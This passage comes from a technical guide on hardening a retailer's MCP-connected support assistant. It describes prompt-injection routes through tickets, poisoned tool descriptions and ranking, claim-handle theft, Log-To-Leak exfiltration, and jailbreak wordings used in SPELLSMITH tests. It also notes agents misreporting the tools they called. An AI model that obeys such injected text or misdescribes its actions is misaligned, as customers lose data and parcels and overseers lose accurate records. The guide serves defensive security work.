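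The host can also reduce what the model receives. If the firm's tool returns structured data, the host can pass on only the depot and the delivery date, leaving out the delivery notes. It must also discard the text part of the result, because under the Model Context Protocol, servers should repeat the structured data there for older clients. Servers can mark content as meant for the user and not the model, but a hostile server could mark it wrongly, so the retailer should rely on its own list of fields. Without the delivery notes, the model can't identify which neighbour took the parcel, so staff have to read the notes on their screens.

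### Checking whether a flow suits its purpose

Some data should not be sent to a tool, even if the tool could use it. The delivery firm could use a customer's complaint to retrain a driver, but the customer wrote it to the retailer.

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, which covers cases like this, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people gave it. Privacy does not require secrecy, since patients want their doctors to know about their illnesses. A flow of information has five defining features, and changing any of them can make it inappropriate.

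| | Parcel look-up | Free address checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Retailer's assistant | Retailer's assistant |
| Recipient | Delivery firm | Unknown operator |
| Person concerned | Customer | Customer |
| Type of information | Delivery address | Delivery address |
| Condition of sharing | The firm uses it to deliver the parcel | Nothing limits what the operator does with it |

The sender, customer and address are the same in both columns, so a filter that only looked for addresses would treat the two flows alike. A check based on contextual integrity would allow the first and block the second.

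In 2025 researchers applied the idea to MCP in the Model Contextual Integrity Protocol (MCIP). *When MCP Servers Attack* describes MCIP as an enhanced protocol with its own set of test conversations, MCIP-Bench, on which existing models showed weak awareness of safety risks. This is a reason not to let the assistant's own model decide whether a flow is appropriate. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, similarly argues that safe tool use depends less on a model inferring the right behaviour from text than on interfaces that make permissions and trust explicit.

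For the retailer, this means a written list of allowed data flows that ordinary code enforces. Tracking numbers may go to the delivery firm to look up a delivery, new addresses may go there to redirect one, and complaints may go only to the ticket server. The code blocks anything else.

Such a list works well for fields of a known type but poorly for free text, where code can't distinguish a delivery instruction from a medical detail. Someone also has to decide the norms, which vary with the request. A customer's phone number normally doesn't belong in a parcel enquiry, but it does if the customer asks the driver to call. If the list has no entry for that, the assistant will refuse a reasonable request until a staff member steps in.

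### Keeping servers apart

Each client connects to only one server, but the host usually puts text from all the servers into one context. Text from a tool that is never called can therefore lead the model to redirect a parcel. To prevent this, the host has to run the model several times, with different text each time.

For a parcel enquiry, the host could use three steps. In the reading step, the model receives the ticket but no tools, and returns a tracking number and one value from a fixed list, such as "locate" or "redirect". In the delivery step, the model has the delivery firm's tools but receives only those two values. In the writing step, it drafts a reply from the ticket and the tracking result, again without tools. An instruction hidden in the ticket can distort the reading or the reply, but it never reaches the delivery step, where the model can act. If staff want the address checker,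 it gets its own step and receives only an address.

In their survey, Jing and colleagues find that several recent designs, under names such as privilege separation and typed interfaces, all use the structure of the system to enforce the boundary instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt. The survey doesn't measure how much protection this gives.

The separation fails if free text crosses between the steps. A "notes" field added for convenience or a memory shared by all the steps would let an injected instruction through. Jing and colleagues cite work on teams of agents in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to the others. Even a value in the right format can be false. A customer could put someone else's tracking number in a ticket, so the customer server still has to confirm that the parcel belongs to the person who wrote the ticket.

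Three model calls take longer and cost more than one, and a fixed list cannot capture a request such as "leave it with number 12, not number 14". The retailer can pass requests like that to staff.

The July revision also lets hosts fetch fewer tool lists. Under the old protocol, a tool list could differ between sessions, so a host with three separate agents and three servers had to fetch up to nine lists. The lists no longer depend on sessions, so the host can fetch three and share them among the agents, as Alexander explains. The host can also give a claim's handle to the delivery step alone, whereas with sessions, agents shared either all of a server's state or none of it.

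### Loading tool definitions on demand

A host can start by giving the model a search tool instead of every tool definition. The model describes what it needs, and the host adds the few definitions that match best.

Anthropic published figures for its own version of this in November 2025. In an example with more than 50 MCP tools, the context before any work began shrank from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On Anthropic's internal MCP tests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved less, from 79.5% to 88.1%, because it was already much more accurate with every tool loaded and so had less to gain from search. In tests by Repantis and colleagues, a shorter, variable list also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by six points.

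The July revision made tool lists cacheable, which saves the client from fetching the definitions again. The model still reads every definition that the host puts in the context, so StackOne points out that caching doesn't solve the same problem, although some commentators thought it did.

The retailer has only three servers, with perhaps 9,000 tokens of descriptions, so loading definitions on demand would save it far fewer tokens than it saved Anthropic. Security is a better reason to do it, because a poisoned definition has no effect on a conversation that never loads it.

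But attackers can exploit the search itself, because it ranks tools by text that their operators wrote. A hostile operator can write a description that matches many requests without including any suspicious instruction. In tests by Wang and colleagues, rewriting a tool's description in plain, accurate terms was enough to win most choices between equivalent tools. Jing and colleagues count discovery and ranking among the points that now need protection, and cite attacks on tool selection. A poisoned address checker that ranks highly for "change delivery address" would appear, with its instruction, just when a customer asks for a redirection.

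The retailer can make this harder by searching only definitions that a person has approved, and by having the search read short summaries written by its own staff. It can also rank a trusted server's tools ahead of others that match equally well. These summaries take work to maintain, and a poor one can keep the search from finding a useful tool. The retailer should always load `track_parcel`, which it needs constantly, and search for the rest. If an outside company runs the search, the retailer should also check the queries sent to it, because the model may describe a customer's problem in them.

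### Limiting what a token allows

The measures so far make it less likely that the model will attempt something harmful. Permissions decide what happens when it does.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets a token for a remote server. If the client sends the delivery firm's server a request without a token, the server refuses it and can name the scope the client needs, such as permission to read tracking data. The client then asks the firm's authorization server for a token and must state which MCP server the token is for. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must check each time that the token was issued for it. The address checker's operator therefore can't take a token it received for its own server and use it at the delivery firm.

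A server also must not pass a client's token on to the systems behind it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough and explains that it bypasses controls and confuses audit records. If the delivery firm's server forwarded the retailer's token to a warehouse system, the warehouse logs might show the request as coming from the wrong party.

A token for look-ups should not allow redirections. When an employee first asks for a redirection, the firm's server refuses the call and specifies the missing scope, and the client requests a broader token. The employee may have to approve this, which interrupts the work. The Model Context Protocol suggests that servers request related scopes together to reduce interruptions, but each token then allows more.

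This process can grant too much permission in two ways. If the server's first refusal does not specify a scope, the client should request every scope the server advertises, so a server that advertises all its scopes, which the guidance lists as a common mistake, will issue its most powerful tokens by default. Permissions also accumulate, because the client is supposed to request each new scope together with those it already had. After one redirection, every later look-up therefore also carries permission to redirect parcels until the token expires. The retailer could keep a look-up token for routine calls and request a short-lived one for each redirection, but this would require more approvals.

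The Agentic AI Foundation describes a stricter arrangement at GitHub, whose automated agent workflows run the MCP server in read-only mode. A separate job with its own permissions handles write operations, and a gateway decides which tools an agent can see. The retailer could copy this by letting the assistant draft a redirection that another program carries out once a person has approved it.

These rules have gaps. Authorization is still optional in MCP, and the rules don't apply to local servers, which take their credentials from the environment on the user's computer. A scope also covers a kind of action rather than a particular parcel, so a token that allows redirection may allow it for every parcel the retailer has sent. The server therefore has to check ownership on each call.

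### Protecting state between calls

A server hands its unfinished work to the client in a string called `requestState`, which needs protection against tampering. That protection can depend on the development kit. The TypeScript kit leaves the string unprotected unless the developer switches on a signing helper, whose signatures expire after ten minutes by default, according to Model Context Protocol. The Python kit protects every outgoing string and checks every returning one, as Model Context Protocol's *request_state* explains. The retailer should find out which kit its ticket and customer servers use, and ask the delivery firm which kit its own servers use.

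A server that stores personal data in the string should encrypt the string as well as sign it. Neither encryption nor signing stops someone from sending a valid string twice before it expires. If the string approves a refund, the server needs its own record of whether it has already paid the refund.

The cache setting for a list of tools should be "private" unless every caller gets the same list. Each group of callers with its own authorization then has to fetch its own copy, but a positive `ttlMs` reduces repeat fetches by letting each group reuse its copy for a limited time. The "private" setting does not control access, and Model Context Protocol requires servers to apply proper access checks whatever the cache setting is.

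Sensitive arguments should stay out of HTTP headers. If the delivery firm marks the postcode with `x-mcp-header`, the retailer can refuse the tool or ask the firm to remove the mark. Without the mark, the firm would have to choose a regional data centre by reading the body of each request or by using a less revealing value, such as a region code.

### How an attacker can misuse a handle

A handle such as `clm_7f3a9` sits in the model's context, where injected text can get at it in two ways.

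An attacker can get the assistant to reveal another customer's handle by submitting a ticket that asks it to confirm all open claim numbers. The attacker then calls the delivery firm's server with that handle as an argument. If the server looks up the claim by the handle alone, the attacker can read or change the claim.

An attacker can also plant a handle by opening their own claim with the firm and writing in a ticket that the claim's handle belongs to the damaged parcel under discussion. The assistant then adds photographs, an address and a description of the damage to the attacker's claim, where the attacker reads them.

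Kale's description of a handle that someone reads or plants through prompt injection as a valid credential is true only of servers that fail to check who is calling. Under Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and it should store each handle under the authenticated user's identity. If it followed this guidance, the firm's server would refuse the attacker who presents the retailer's handle and the retailer's assistant when it presents the attacker's handle.

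Alexander thinks the change to handles increases exposure but does not create a new kind of weakness. The old Python kit, for example, found a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the caller had started it. This is a fair point about stolen identifiers, but an attacker could not have got a session identifier from the model by writing a request in a ticket, because the model never saw one. Alexander also expected handles to end up in chat logs and in the instructions that one agent gives another.

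Tying a handle to an identity solves only part of the retailer's problem, because the assistant opens every claim under the retailer's account. Suppose a customer learns another customer's claim number from a forwarded email and asks the assistant to pay that claim into a new bank account. The firm receives the right token and handle, so it has no reason to object. Only the retailer knows which customer each claim belongs to, so its host should record this when it opens a claim and check it before each later call. Separate tokens for each customer would also work, but the firm would have to support them.

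Servers without authentication have no identity to check, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. If the lifetime is short, the claim may expire before the customer answers a question. The model can also lose a handle when the host summarises a long conversation. In both cases, a clear error message helps the model open a new claim or ask for the old one.

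Perhaps few servers need handles. Alexander's proposal includes an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, which found that 2.5% stored application data under a session identifier. The delivery firm's simplest protection might be to handle claims only on its website.

### Showing each caller only what it may use

The July revision still lets a server vary its tool list by the caller's token, because the token arrives with every request. However, it no longer lets the list vary by connection or change as a side effect of another request. Previously, a database server could hide its query tool until the client had called a tool to connect, but now it must list the query tool from the start.

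A server can keep callers without a token from seeing any tools by requiring authorization for the list. It should not use the client's name to decide which tools to show, because any caller can make up a name. Akamai lists manipulation of client-controlled metadata among the risks that the new revision adds.

Hiding a tool does not stop anyone from calling it by name, so the server still has to check permissions on each call. For a similar reason, the maintainers removed a request that listed all of a server's long-running tasks. They concluded that without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to the caller's own tasks.

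Filtering the tool list also conflicts with asking for permissions step by step. If the list omits `redirect_parcel` until the token allows it, the model never tries to call it, and the server never reports the missing scope. The assistant may then tell the customer that redirection is impossible. The retailer can avoid this by giving staff a button that requests the broader token before the model fetches the list again.

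A2A offers a similar choice, with a basic Agent Card for everyone and a fuller one for authenticated callers. If the retailer ran a billing agent, its public card could list answering questions about invoices, while the fuller card added skills such as issuing credit notes to approved partners. A partner that hasn't authenticated might pass over the agent because the public card omits the skill the partner needs. The fuller card goes to every partner with valid credentials, so it shouldn't contain secrets either.

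### Context channels that MCP has withdrawn

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers applied some of this to the protocol itself by deprecating three features that let context flow between client and server outside ordinary tool calls. The features still work, but developers of new software should not adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date for a revision without them.

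| Feature | What it does | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which directories or files to work on | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server configuration |
| Sampling | Lets a server ask the host's model to write text | The server calls a model provider directly |
| Sampling's `includeContext` option | Asks the client to add context from this server or from all connected servers | Omit it, or set it to "none" |
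| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | Standard error for local servers, or OpenTelemetry |

The maintainers had already discouraged two values of `includeContext` in November 2025. The delivery firm could have used one of them, "allServers", to ask for context from the ticket and customer servers, which contradicts MCP's principle that one server should not see into another. The maintainers give no reason for this change in their list of deprecated features.

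Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, mainly cites low adoption and complexity as reasons for deprecating the other three features. Few clients supported Roots, and servers did not have to respect them. Sampling was hard to build because it required human approval, rules for choosing a model and security checks. Security was a further benefit, since Sampling gave servers a route for prompt injection and data theft through the client, and Roots revealed part of the user's file system.

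Removing Sampling protects the host's model but can make data sharing harder to see. With Sampling, a server's prompt passed through the retailer's host, where a person could review it. If the delivery firm now calls a model provider itself, it may send that provider any customer text it holds without the retailer knowing. The retailer should ask the firm whether it does this.

A client can close the Roots and Sampling channels before 2027 by leaving them out of its declared capabilities, because a server must not ask for a feature that the client has not declared.

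### The support assistant before and after

The table applies the six measures to the connection with the delivery firm. The "before" column assumes that nobody had yet tried to reduce anything.

| Field | Before | After | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Any text the firm's schema accepts | A tracking number in a fixed format; a postcode only on request | Retailer |
| Client details | Name, version, website and description | Name and version | Retailer |
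| Capabilities | Roots, Sampling and forms | Forms only | Retailer |
| Log level | Sent with each request | Omitted | Retailer |
| Trace identifiers | The same for all three servers, with `baggage` | New for each server, without `baggage` | Retailer |
| Ticket text | In the same context as the firm's tools | Only in the reading and writing steps | Retailer |
| Tool definitions | All servers' definitions in every conversation | `track_parcel` always; others after a search | Retailer |
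| Result | Everything the firm returns | Depot and date for the model; notes for staff | Retailer |
| Access token | Tracking and redirection | Tracking; redirection for one approved call | Both |
| `Mcp-Param-` headers | Customer's postcode | None | Firm |
| `requestState` | Readable text | Encrypted, tied to the user, valid for ten minutes | Firm |
| Claim handle | Works for anyone who has it | Tied to the retailer's account; host checks the customer | Both |
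| Tool list | "Public", the same for everyone | "Private", limited to the token's scopes | Firm |

The retailer should start with the eight changes it can make alone. It should make them one at a time and repeat its test on old tickets after each, because if it made several at once and the task success rate fell, it would not know which one was responsible. The three steps and the shortened results are the most likely to cause problems, since both take information away from the model.

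After these changes, the firm still learns how often customers ask about parcels, and the company that runs the model still receives every ticket.

The retailer can test some of the firm's changes from outside. It can open a claim under one test account and try to read it with another test account's token. It can alter one character of a `requestState` string, send it back, and see whether the server rejects it. It can also try to call `redirect_parcel` by name with a token that covers only tracking. If any of these attempts succeeds, the retailer should keep claims and redirections out of the assistant until the firm fixes the fault.

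## Adding metadata that protects the connection

Some fields make a connection safer, so the retailer would lose protection by cutting them. If its client discarded the delivery firm's annotations, for example, the host would have to treat `track_parcel` as a tool that might destroy data and prompt staff to confirm every look-up, which would worsen approval fatigue.

A sentence in a tool description, such as "never open a file whose path came from a customer", protects the connection only if the model follows it. If the host instead labels a ticket "untrusted" and ordinary code checks the label before each call, the label helps even when an injected instruction has misled the model. But the code also enforces false labels, so it matters who wrote the label.

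### Security guidance that the model reads

Shi and colleagues also examined 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In 43 of them, the server let an outsider's text reach a sensitive operation, such as a system command, without proper checks. The retailer's ticket server would have this flaw if its tool for opening attachments accepted any file path. A customer could then submit a ticket that asks for an "attachment" and gives the path of the server's password file.

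The proper remedy is to correct the server's code, but that takes time. Fixes changed 204 lines on average and arrived 37 days after disclosure, and attackers could still exploit four of the 41 repaired flaws. In July 2026 Shi and colleagues proposed SPELLSMITH, which leaves the server alone and changes what the model reads. It has three steps:

1. SPELLSMITH uses each tool's name, description and input schema to estimate which sensitive operations the tool can perform and which arguments might carry an outsider's text.
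2. It adds these estimates to the tool's description, with the type of vulnerability to expect and rules for refusing a call.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the arguments, and to refuse or revise an unsafe call.

The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on real vulnerabilities, using ten known ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. They tested only GPT-4o. The table shows the share of the 792 cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

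| Text added to the description | Without the second check | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about such vulnerabilities | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| Warning about the vulnerability that SPELLSMITH identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The 0.13% is a single case. The second check alone cut the successful cases from 506 to 25. Warnings about the wrong vulnerability worked nearly as well as accurate ones, so much of the benefit apparently comes from making the model more cautious in general.

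A warier model may also refuse honest requests, and Shi and colleagues report no results for harmless tasks. Their introduction mentions adversarial tests, but they report none against an attacker who knows about the defence. That attacker could write a ticket that answers the second check in advance, perhaps by claiming that a manager has approved the request. Before adopting SPELLSMITH, the retailer should run its old tickets with and without the defence and count the wrongful refusals.

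SPELLSMITH also assumes that the tool's provider and server are honest and that the attack arrives in the user's input. If the free address checker's operator is hostile, SPELLSMITH bases its risk estimate on text that the attacker wrote. The operator can also write a fake security rule in the same field. In the Log-To-Leak attack, the hidden instruction cited compliance as the reason for copying data to the attacker's logging tool. The second check might approve that call because the description presents it as normal practice.

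The retailer should therefore use this kind of guidance only for servers it trusts, and write it in its own client. It should still fix the ticket server's code, which can reject a bad path regardless of the model's output.

### Annotations that the host reads

A host can act on a tool's annotations in its own code, without involving the model. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post about the four behavioural hints, gives an example of what a host can do with each:

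| Annotation | Value to assume if it is missing | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeat the call after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

The cautious defaults protect a host when a server omits annotations, but not when it supplies false ones. A hostile server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the annotation looks the same as an accurate one. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to call all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight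 to give them.

A host can safely act on an untrusted annotation that adds checks. If the address checker marks its own tool as destructive, the worst result is a needless warning. Claims that reduce checks, such as `readOnlyHint: true`, need evidence from outside the server. The retailer can test `track_parcel` itself, record in its host that the tool only reads data, and delete that record if the definition changes.

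Each annotation also describes only one tool, but the danger often comes from a combination of tools. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The support assistant has all three because it reads customer records, reads strangers' tickets and writes replies, and no annotation on `track_parcel` could show this.

Few hosts made full use of annotations in March 2026. According to the maintainers, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts, and most treated installing a server as the only sign of trust.

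### Proposed labels for trust and sensitivity

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labels for the data that tools return as well as for the tools. The labels would mark a result as sensitive, private, from an open source or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. Requests would carry such labels too, so that the labels persist as data move from one tool to another. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal for checks before a call, summarizes the fields. Morrow and Reichel's proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The interest group behind the charter can only recommend changes to the protocol.

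Even if the maintainers adopt these labels, servers will write many of them, so a hostile server could mark a malicious result as harmless. The retailer can add labels on its own two servers without waiting for the standard, since the maintainers suggest using `_meta` for labels that matter only where one organisation runs both client and server. Ordinary clients would ignore such a label, but the retailer's own host could enforce it.

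*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg, in which whoever deploys the agent sorts the tools into red and blue. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it does something that an attacker must not trigger. The agent avoids using both kinds in one session. At the retailer, reading a ticket is red and redirecting a parcel is blue, so a person would have to handle any redirection that a customer requested by ticket.

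### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control applies the same idea to individual pieces of data. As Microsoft describes it, the host labels every piece of data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before a tool runs.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity part of each label records whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part records who may read it, for example as a list of permitted readers. When the model combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece was untrusted, and only people who could read every piece may read the result.

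Before each call, ordinary code applies two rules:

- A call with important consequences may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
- Data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if every member of *R* is a permitted reader.

Suppose a staff member asks where the parcel in ticket 4182 is. The retailer might label the data like this:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
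| Staff member's question | Trusted | Anyone |
| Text of the ticket | Untrusted | Retailer, customer |
| Tracking number in the customer record | Trusted | Retailer, customer, delivery firm |
| Email address in the customer record | Trusted | Retailer, customer |

Under a simple version of the rules, everything the model writes after reading the ticket and the record inherits their combined label, which marks it as untrusted and limits its readers to the retailer and the customer. The host would then block even the tracking number from being sent to the delivery firm that issued it. Researchers call this build-up of unnecessary restrictions label creep.

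FIDES avoids much of it by hiding restricted data from the model. The parcel enquiry then runs as follows:

1. The model requests the ticket. The host stores the text under a variable name, such as `#ticket_0`, and shows the model only that name.
2. The model requests the customer record, using the customer number that the ticket server assigned. The host stores the tracking number and the email address as separate variables.
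3. The model calls `track_parcel` with the variable for the tracking number. The host's code checks that the delivery firm may read this value, inserts the real number and sends the call.

An instruction hidden in the ticket can't affect this choice of tool, because the model never reads the ticket. If the firm's schema also includes a field for the customer's message, the model might supply `#ticket_0`, but the host will block the call because the firm isn't among the ticket's readers. A summary of the ticket inherits the ticket's label, so the rule also covers paraphrases, which the search for marked strings in an earlier test could not catch.

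Sometimes the next step depends on what the ticket says, such as whether the customer wants the parcel redirected. FIDES can have a separate model, without tools, read the ticket and answer only yes or no. A malicious ticket can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The new address is still untrusted, so the retailer's rule for `redirect_parcel` would send the request to a person. In the previous section, the retailer kept the ticket away from the firm's tools by designing three steps by hand. Labels can enforce the same separation for tasks that nobody planned.

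FIDES has a serious gap for MCP, because it trusts all tool descriptions. If the address checker's description instructs the model to redirect parcels to an attacker's address, the host trusts both the instruction and the address, and the redirection goes ahead. The confidentiality rule would still stop the assistant from sending customer records to the address checker. The framework allows labels on tool definitions, so the retailer could mark this one untrusted, but then its presence in a conversation would block important actions. It would be simpler to leave the address checker out of conversations that need those actions.

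### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using GPT-4o. Without any protection, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. With the label checks, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and found that no attack had really worked.)

The researchers had labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right. It doesn't show how often a company would label its data correctly, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through.

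The next table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed between 16 and 46 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, so the gap should be smaller with a better model. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

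In CaMeL, an earlier system, one model writes a program from the user's request before any tool runs, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted results. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extend this approach to agents that remember results between requests. In their example, an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. SPA keeps the original labels on stored data, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0.0%, but SPA completed only 29.0% of tasks with the label checks, compared with 53.0% without them. SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, which addresses the gap in FIDES, but it then often failed to match the plan to an available tool.

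*Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by estimating which inputs influenced a call and dropping the labels of the others. It removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and none of 34 attack calls got past a rule like FIDES's. With only 34 calls, though, the true failure rate could be almost 9%, and an estimate can't give the guarantee that complete label tracking gives.

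A person could also approve exceptions, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests for cases where an agent legitimately has to follow outside documentation or release sensitive data. The paper recommends keeping permissions narrow and adding labels as well. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The retailer could try FIDES first on redirections and refunds, where an attack would do the most damage.

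### Signatures show who wrote a definition

Signed tool definitions would reveal that a stranger had taken over the delivery firm's server, as long as the firm kept its signing key elsewhere. Agent2Agent (A2A) already lets providers sign their Agent Cards. But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about an agent's skills or instructions meant to steer other agents.

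*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing MCP tool definitions and every message, and giving each agent a cryptographic identity. It would also detect replayed messages, so an attacker couldn't resend an old, valid redirection. Sharif updated the proposal in August 2026, but it is one person's draft, and the internet's standards body has not adopted it. Signatures complement pinning because they show whether a changed definition came from the same publisher, but they don't show whether the change is acceptable.

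### Rules about what tools actually do

A host can also rely on rules about a tool's observed behaviour instead of the server's claims. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects evidence about each tool in four layers: its description, the operating-system functions it uses, its effects in a simulated run, and its source code. It treats the description as untrusted. Software turns the evidence into facts, such as "this tool contacts the network", and applies written rules to them.

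The same rules determine whether to admit a tool and whether to allow a particular call. At the retailer, one rule might block any call that sends data outside the company after an earlier call read a customer record, unless the recipient is on an approved list. Such a rule catches dangerous combinations of calls that annotations miss.

The researchers tested 16 tools, eight of which they had made malicious without changing the descriptions. With evidence from descriptions, system functions and simulated runs, the rules classified 88% of the tools correctly, with an F1 score of 0.86, which corresponds to rejecting six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding source code revealed more risky behaviour but led the rules to reject harmless tools with powerful functions.

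The rules also gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios for individual calls. A conventional program and a language model given the same facts did too, so the test doesn't show that the formal rule language helped. Performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations of tools. The retailer could write a few such rules in ordinary code. It can't examine the software on a remote server like the delivery firm's, so it would have to base those rules on the requests and responses it can see.

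### Traces as a record of what happened

None of these measures will stop every attack, so the retailer needs records that let it reconstruct one. An agent's own account is not enough, because Hao and Tan found that agents can omit, rename or misdescribe the tools they called. They judge each test by the recorded protocol messages instead, and they list missing audit logs among six common mistakes by server developers.

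Some leaks are visible only in a trace. Suppose a customer uploads a photo of a damaged parcel with an address written on the box, and the assistant redirects the parcel to that address. The tool definitions would look harmless, but a trace would show the address passing from the photo into the tool call.

For each call, the retailer could record the tool, a hash of its definition at the time, the arguments and their labels, the rule that allowed the call, and the person who approved it. A gateway or the host should write this record, because a hostile server could falsify its own.

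The trace identifier connects records from different systems. Model Context Protocol standardises the names of the trace fields so that these records can be matched. According to the protocol, these fields may contain identifiers that link records.

Storing a keyed hash of a tracking number hides the number from anyone without the secret key and still lets investigators find every call that used the same number. An ordinary hash would not hide it, because a thief could hash all 680 billion possible numbers and look for a match.

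### What protective fields reveal

Each of these additions creates new data that someone could read.

| Addition | Who might read it | What it reveals | How to limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELLSMITH's guidance | Anyone who can list the tools | Likely weaknesses, down to the argument | Add the guidance in the retailer's client |
| Annotations | Anyone who can list the tools | Which tools can change or delete data | Require a token for the list |
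| Lists of permitted readers | Servers and logs that receive the labels | Names of people and what they may see | Keep labels in the host; name groups instead of people |
| Sensitivity labels on requests | The server that receives the call | That the conversation includes private data | Remove them before the call leaves the company |
| Signed messages | The server, and anyone it shows them to | Proof that the retailer sent that exact request | Sign only calls with important consequences |
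| Traces | Whoever runs the collector | The sequence of calls, and any customer data in the arguments | Restrict access and delete old records |

Refusals can also reveal the rules. FIDES tells the model when a rule has blocked a call, so it can try another way to complete the task. If the assistant passes the reason on, a customer could learn the rules by sending slightly different tickets. SPA never reports a failed check to the model that wrote the plan, which prevents an attacker from using the checks to refine an unsafe plan. However, the task also ends when the model makes an ordinary mistake. The retailer could give the model a general refusal, such as "this action needs approval", and put the exact reason in the audit record.

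## Weighing the benefit of a field against its risk

Suppose the delivery firm offers its tool definitions in a full version and a short one. The full version helps the assistant finish more tasks, but it gives whoever controls the firm's server more room to mislead the model. The retailer can test both effects, but the results are in different units, so someone has to decide whether the extra completed tasks justify the extra risk.

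### Reporting task success beside attack success

A model that stops calling tools gives an attacker fewer openings, so its attack success rate falls even though it fails the user. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injected prompts, therefore treats three measures as essential: tasks completed without an attack, tasks completed under attack, and attack success.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a filter that judges each sentence in a tool's result using the user's request and the surrounding sentences. When the researchers withheld the surrounding sentences, attack success on a set of complex workflows fell from 8.6% to 4.9%. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks, down from 36.7%, because the filter removed text the agent needed.

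Similarly, *ASPI* (2026) finds that a low attack success rate tells little about a model that completes few tasks.

Agents can complete most of their tasks and still be vulnerable to attack. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, an attack through a tool's description succeeded 59% of the time while agents completed 81% of their tasks. When the hostile tool's name no longer clashed with another tool's, attack success fell to 17% and task completion fell to 65%.

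Hu and colleagues kept their measures of the Log-To-Leak attack separate because a single score could have made a prompt that often triggered the extra call but sent incomplete data look as good as one that captured everything.

### What a combined score hides

A single number makes options easier to rank. For MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of tasks completed under attack, *U*, by the share of attacks that fail, where *A* is the attack success rate:

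score = *U* × (1 − *A*)

The published scores multiply the share of tasks a model completed by the share of attacks on it that failed. GPT-4o mini completed 71.96% of tasks, and 58.56% of attacks on it succeeded, for a score of 29.8%. Llama 3.1 70B completed 37.49% of tasks, and 23.37% of attacks succeeded, for a score of 28.7%. The scores are almost equal, although GPT-4o mini completed nearly twice as many tasks and two and a half times as many attacks on it succeeded. A company whose assistant only looks up parcels might prefer GPT-4o mini, while one whose assistant issues refunds might prefer Llama.

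The formula implies an exchange rate between attack success and task success that nobody chose. Near GPT-4o mini's results, a one-point drop in attack success offsets a loss of about 1.7 points in task success. Near Llama's results, it offsets a loss of only half a point. Neither rate depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that task success and attack failure are unrelated. If an agent completes 70% of tasks and half of all attacks succeed, the score is 35%. But the share of runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on whether the two tend to happen together.

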